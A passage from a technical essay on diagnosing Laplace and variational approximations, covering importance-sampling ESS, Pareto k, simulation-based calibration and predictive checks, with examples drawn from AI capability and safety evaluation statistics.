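3. Compute the effective sample size, ESS = (Σw)² / Σw².
4. Use the weighted points to recompute the interval.

If the Gaussian is exact, all the weights are equal and the ESS is K. Four points with weights of 1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 have an ESS of only 1.6, because one point has most of the weight.

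The safety test with one failure in 50 trials is a good example because the exact answer is known. The Laplace interval for the failure rate, computed on the log-odds scale, was 1.0% to 14.1%, and the exact interval was 0.5% to 10.4%. The table groups draws from the Gaussian by failure rate and scales the weights to average one.

| Failure rate | Share of Gaussian draws | Average weight | Share after weighting |
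|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | 2.8% | 3.3 | 9.2% |
| 1% to 2% | 14.7% | 1.2 | 17.9% |
| 2% to 5% | 47.3% | 0.97 | 45.9% |
| 5% to 10% | 27.3% | 0.87 | 23.8% |
| Above 10% | 7.8% | 0.40 | 3.1% |

Draws from the Gaussian include too few low rates and too many high ones, and the weights correct both errors. With 4,000 draws, the ESS is about 3,200. The upper end of the corrected interval is 10.4%, with a sampling error of about 0.15 percentage points. The check takes 4,000 density evaluations and no gradients, whereas the default NUTS run described earlier took about 120,000 gradients.

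Lovick and colleagues treat an ESS/K of about 0.5 or more as a sign that the Laplace approximation is good. Between about 0.3 and 0.5, they consider the approximation imperfect but say the weights can still improve the result. They recommend repeating the check at many values of the parameters of interest. In a model of stock-market volatility, the median ESS/K was 0.67, but it was 0.09 or less at a tenth of the parameter values.

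### Why a score of 0.10 can be harmless

A low ESS/K in a large model doesn't mean that any single interval is bad. The 500-parameter test model scored only 0.10, although its interval for mean ability agreed with MCMC. The score measures the joint fit to all 500 abilities and difficulties, so small errors multiply. If the parameters were independent and each had an ESS/K of 0.995, the joint ESS/K would be 0.995⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.08. With 5,000 parameters of the same quality, it would be about 10⁻¹¹, and no practical number of draws would be enough.

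Errors in the estimated likelihood affect the interval for mean ability, μ, only if they vary with μ. An analyst can check whether they do by using the weights to calculate a correction to the log-likelihood at each end of the interval and comparing the two. The correction at a given μ is the logarithm of the average weight (with the Gaussian and the posterior both on their original scales). With 5,000 draws and an ESS of 500, each correction has a sampling error of about 0.04 nats, so the difference between them has an error of about 0.06. A difference of that size would move the estimate of μ by less than 0.02 standard deviations, so the comparison is precise enough to be useful even when ESS/K is 0.10.

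### The Pareto k diagnostic

The ESS can be unreliable because it depends heavily on the few largest weights, and the draws may miss the places where the weights would be largest. In *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling*, Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry (2015) fit a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard model for extreme values, to the largest weights (190 of them for 4,000 draws). Its shape parameter, k, describes how heavy the upper tail of the weights is.

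| Estimated k | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | The weights have a finite variance, and weighted estimates settle down quickly |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | The variance is infinite, but the estimates are still usable |
| Above 0.7 | The estimates converge too slowly to trust |
| 1 or more | Even the average weight is infinite |

The method also replaces the largest weights with the values expected under the fitted distribution, so that one extreme draw can't dominate the result. *An importance sampling approach for reliable and efficient inference* (2022) points out that this smoothing can't correct for a Gaussian that is too far from the posterior. However, k indicates when that has happened. Vehtari and colleagues also suggest computing k for the weight multiplied by the reported quantity, which for METR's data could be the 80% time horizon.

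*Yes, but Did It Work?* (Yao, Vehtari and colleagues, 2018) tested k on variational inference, a fast method that searches a family of simple distributions for the one closest to the posterior. In a logistic regression with increasingly correlated predictors, the errors rose sharply once k passed about 0.7. The correlation also made the outcomes easier to predict, so predictive accuracy improved even as the approximation got worse. In a cancer dataset with 7,129 gene measurements and 72 patients, variational inference took minutes and MCMC took hours, but k was 9.8 and the variational approximation was useless.

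The diagnostic can also show that an optimiser stopped too early. In a regression with 100 coefficients, k was 0.61 with a strict stopping rule and 4.4 with the default one.

A k below 0.7 doesn't guarantee a good fit, as the safety test shows. On the probability scale, the Laplace Gaussian puts almost no probability on failure rates above 10%, while the exact posterior puts 3.1% there. By a rough calculation, 4,000 draws would give an ESS/K of 0.4 to 0.5 and a k just under 0.7, so both diagnostics would be near their limits without clearly failing. But nine runs in ten would contain no draw above 10%. Weights can't correct a region with no draws, so in those runs the upper end of the corrected interval would still be below 10%. An evaluator who required only that for release would wrongly release the model.

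The remedy is to draw from a wider distribution. Doubling the Gaussian's standard deviation would put about 90 of the 4,000 draws above 10%. Yao and colleagues suggest a Student-t distribution, which has heavier tails than a Gaussian.

Yao and colleagues advise against computing k separately for each parameter, even though evaluators usually report intervals one at a time. The exact distribution of a single parameter is usually unknown, and an approximation that is much too wide can still have a very low k.

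### Simulation-based calibration

Importance sampling checks one fit to one dataset. Simulation-based calibration checks whether a method gives intervals with the right coverage over many datasets. Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, describe the procedure:

1. Draw a set of true parameter values from the prior.
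2. Simulate a dataset from the model with those values.
3. Fit the model to the simulated data with the method under test, and take, say, 100 draws from the result.
4. Count how many of the draws lie below the true value. This count is the true value's rank.
5. Repeat many times and plot a histogram of the ranks.

If the method is exact, every rank from 0 to 100 is equally likely and the histogram is flat. A U shape means the posteriors are too narrow, because the true value too often falls above or below nearly all the draws. A hump in the middle means the posteriors are too wide. A slope means the estimates are biased. For example, if the draws tend to be too low, high ranks are too common.

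The ranks also give the coverage of every interval, as Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2022) note in *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation*. Bowyer and colleagues ran this kind of test in their simulation with true pass rates drawn from a flat distribution.

Most of the computation in this test goes into refitting. With 1,000 simulated datasets, the estimated coverage of a 95% interval has a standard error of 0.7 percentage points, which is small enough to detect the worst loss of coverage in the 500-parameter test, 3.4 points. With 100 datasets, the standard error is 2.2 points, and that loss could go unnoticed. At 102 seconds per MCMC fit, 1,000 refits of that model would take 28 hours on one GPU, while a Laplace fit that took one second would need 17 minutes. The refits can also run in parallel. METR's analysis already makes about 300,000 logistic fits, so adding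 this test would take almost no extra computation. Laplace draws are also independent, whereas MCMC draws are correlated, which distorts the histogram unless the analyst discards most of them.

Talts and colleagues applied the test to INLA, the nested version of the Laplace approximation, in a model of HIV prevalence across 400 areas of Kenya. They found a slight bias, which they attributed to areas with very few positive results. They considered INLA a good approximation at Kenya's national prevalence of 5.4% but unsuitable at 0.1%, where nearly every count would be zero. Safety tests with very few failures have the same problem.

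The check can miss errors if it ranks the wrong quantities. A program that ignores the data and returns draws from the prior passes when only the parameters are ranked, because the true values also came from the prior and every rank is equally likely. Modrák and colleagues catch this error by also ranking the likelihood of the simulated data, which depends on both the data and the parameters. An evaluator should also rank the quantity in the published claim. If the claim is that one AI model is more capable than another, that quantity is the difference between their abilities, which can fail the check even when each ability passes.

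### Calibration near the observed data

Averaging over the prior can hide a failure that affects only the data at hand. Broad priors also produce unrealistic datasets, so a test on them would mostly check situations that never occur. For example, Epoch's index has flat priors from −50 to 50 for capability and difficulty. With a slope of one, about 94% of the simulated expected scores would be below 5% or above 95%.

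*Posterior SBC* (Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues, 2025) therefore draws the true values from the posterior for the real data. It simulates a new dataset from each draw, refits the model to the real and simulated data together, and computes the rank as before.

They tried both versions on a hierarchical model with 50 groups of five observations, fitted with NUTS. With 500 datasets simulated from the prior, the histograms showed no problem with either the centred or the non-centred form. The posterior version found a problem with both. The centred form was biased when the groups were nearly alike, and the non-centred form was biased when they clearly differed. Stan's warnings also indicated a problem, but only the ranks showed the direction and size of the bias.

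Testing near the data can also be faster. For a model of hare and lynx populations, 250 rounds of the prior version took 6.5 hours, while 500 rounds of the posterior version took 2.5 hours because the simulated data were more realistic and easier to fit. Säilynoja and colleagues note that the test takes seconds with a neural network trained to output posteriors directly. A Laplace fit with a few hundred parameters would be slower than that but still far faster than MCMC.

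### Correcting for skew and heavy tails

If a Laplace fit fails these tests, the analyst can improve it without moving all the way to MCMC. One option is to use more derivatives at the peak. The third derivative measures skew, and the correction formula for the posterior mean given earlier uses it to move the centre of the interval. A standard formula called the Cornish–Fisher expansion then shifts both ends to reflect the longer tail. For one failure in 50 trials, on the log-odds scale, the results are:

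| Method | 95% interval for the failure rate |
|---|---|
| Laplace | 1.0% to 14.1% |
| Laplace with a corrected centre | 0.8% to 11.5% |
| Laplace with a corrected centre and ends | 0.6% to 9.3% |
| Exact | 0.5% to 10.4% |

The first correction removes about 70% of the error at the upper end. The second overcorrects, putting the upper end below 10%, because it accounts for the skew but not for the posterior's larger spread. Importance weights do better here because they use the exact density over the whole range of the draws.

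Lovick and colleagues found a similar pattern with heavy tails. They used the fourth derivative to replace the Gaussian with a Student-t distribution and measured the error in the evidence, the probability of the data under the whole model. With 50 hidden values, the correction reduced the error from −0.97 to −0.10 nats. With 150, it changed the error from −1.80 to +0.61 nats. The correction can't help if the posterior looks Gaussian near its peak but not further out, as in their example where a curve flattens at both ends. In that example, ESS/K was close to 1 where the approximation worked and far below 0.01 where it failed.

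### Variational inference

Like Laplace, variational inference fits a simple distribution by optimisation, but it compares that distribution with the posterior over a range of values, not only at the peak. The most common version, called mean-field, treats the parameters as independent, which usually makes its intervals too narrow. If two parameters have a Gaussian posterior with standard deviations of one and a correlation of ρ, mean-field gives each a standard deviation of √(1 − ρ²), which is 0.6 when ρ is 0.8. The Laplace approximation is exact in this case because the posterior is Gaussian.

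Comparisons between AI models can have the opposite error. Suppose two models' abilities each have a standard deviation of 0.30, and their correlation is 0.8. The difference between them then has a standard deviation of 0.19. A mean-field fit gives 0.18 for each ability, which is too small, and 0.25 for the difference, which is too large. An evaluator could be overconfident about each model's ability and still miss a real improvement between them.

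Mean-field intervals can also be too wide for single parameters. In the Eight Schools example, Yao and colleagues found that mean-field overestimated the spread between schools, which made the interval for each school too wide. The non-centred form fit better than the centred form, and its k was correctly lower (0.64 against 1.00).

Software settings add further errors. In *The Curious Case of the Default Settings*, Andersen, Bersson and Broderick (2026) ran three popular packages on a one-parameter Gaussian posterior, where variational inference should give the exact answer. With PyMC's default settings, the standard deviation was off by about 5%, even after millions of iterations. That is about as large as the Laplace errors for the difficulties in the 500-parameter test. Changing the optimiser or using more random samples per step removed the bias. NumPyro and TensorFlow Probability did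 well on this problem, but TensorFlow Probability can return nonsense without an error message if the user forgets to transform a parameter with a restricted range.

### Starting MCMC from a fast fit

A fast fit can also supply MCMC with starting points and, as in the discussion of Epoch's index, an estimate of the correlations. Säilynoja and colleagues used Pathfinder, the method that builds Gaussians along many optimisation paths, to choose starting points for the hare and lynx model. The posterior had a narrow peak with most of the probability and a wide peak with very little. Chains with random starting points sometimes got stuck on the wide peak, while Pathfinder found both peaks and started the chains on the narrow one.

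Starting MCMC chains from the fast fit saves time when the second peak is unimportant. If both peaks matter, starting every chain on the same one removes the disagreement between chains that R-hat measures. An analyst who uses this shortcut should therefore also start a few chains from widely scattered points.

### Errors that pass every test

Importance weights can fail to reveal a peak that the optimiser missed. Yao and colleagues describe a posterior with 80% of its probability around 0 and 20% around 3. A Gaussian fitted to the first peak has the right shape there, so all the weights are equal, ESS/K is 1 and k is zero. Calibration with true values drawn from the prior can reveal the problem, since some of those values will lie near the missing peak. Calibration around the fitted Gaussian probably won't, because all its true values come from the peak that the optimiser found. Restarting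 the optimiser from random points is a better check for this error.

These tests also can't detect a model with the wrong form, because importance sampling compares the Gaussian with the posterior under the assumed model, and calibration simulates its data from that model. For example, treating METR's repeated attempts as independent would make the interval for a time horizon far too narrow. A Laplace fit to that model could still have a high ESS, a low k and 95% coverage in simulations, because the simulated attempts would be independent too.

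Finding this error requires a posterior predictive check, which simulates results from the fitted model and compares them with the real ones. In METR's data, the check would show that repeated attempts at a task have the same result more often than independent attempts would.

A predictive check won't help if the tasks are unrepresentative, since the model may describe the results on those tasks perfectly. Qiu's mathematics problems came from only ten templates, and the ordinary interval contained the true score only about half the time. Simulated tests with independent problems would have put its coverage close to 95%. To discover the shortfall, an evaluator needs results from other templates or a record of which problems share a template.
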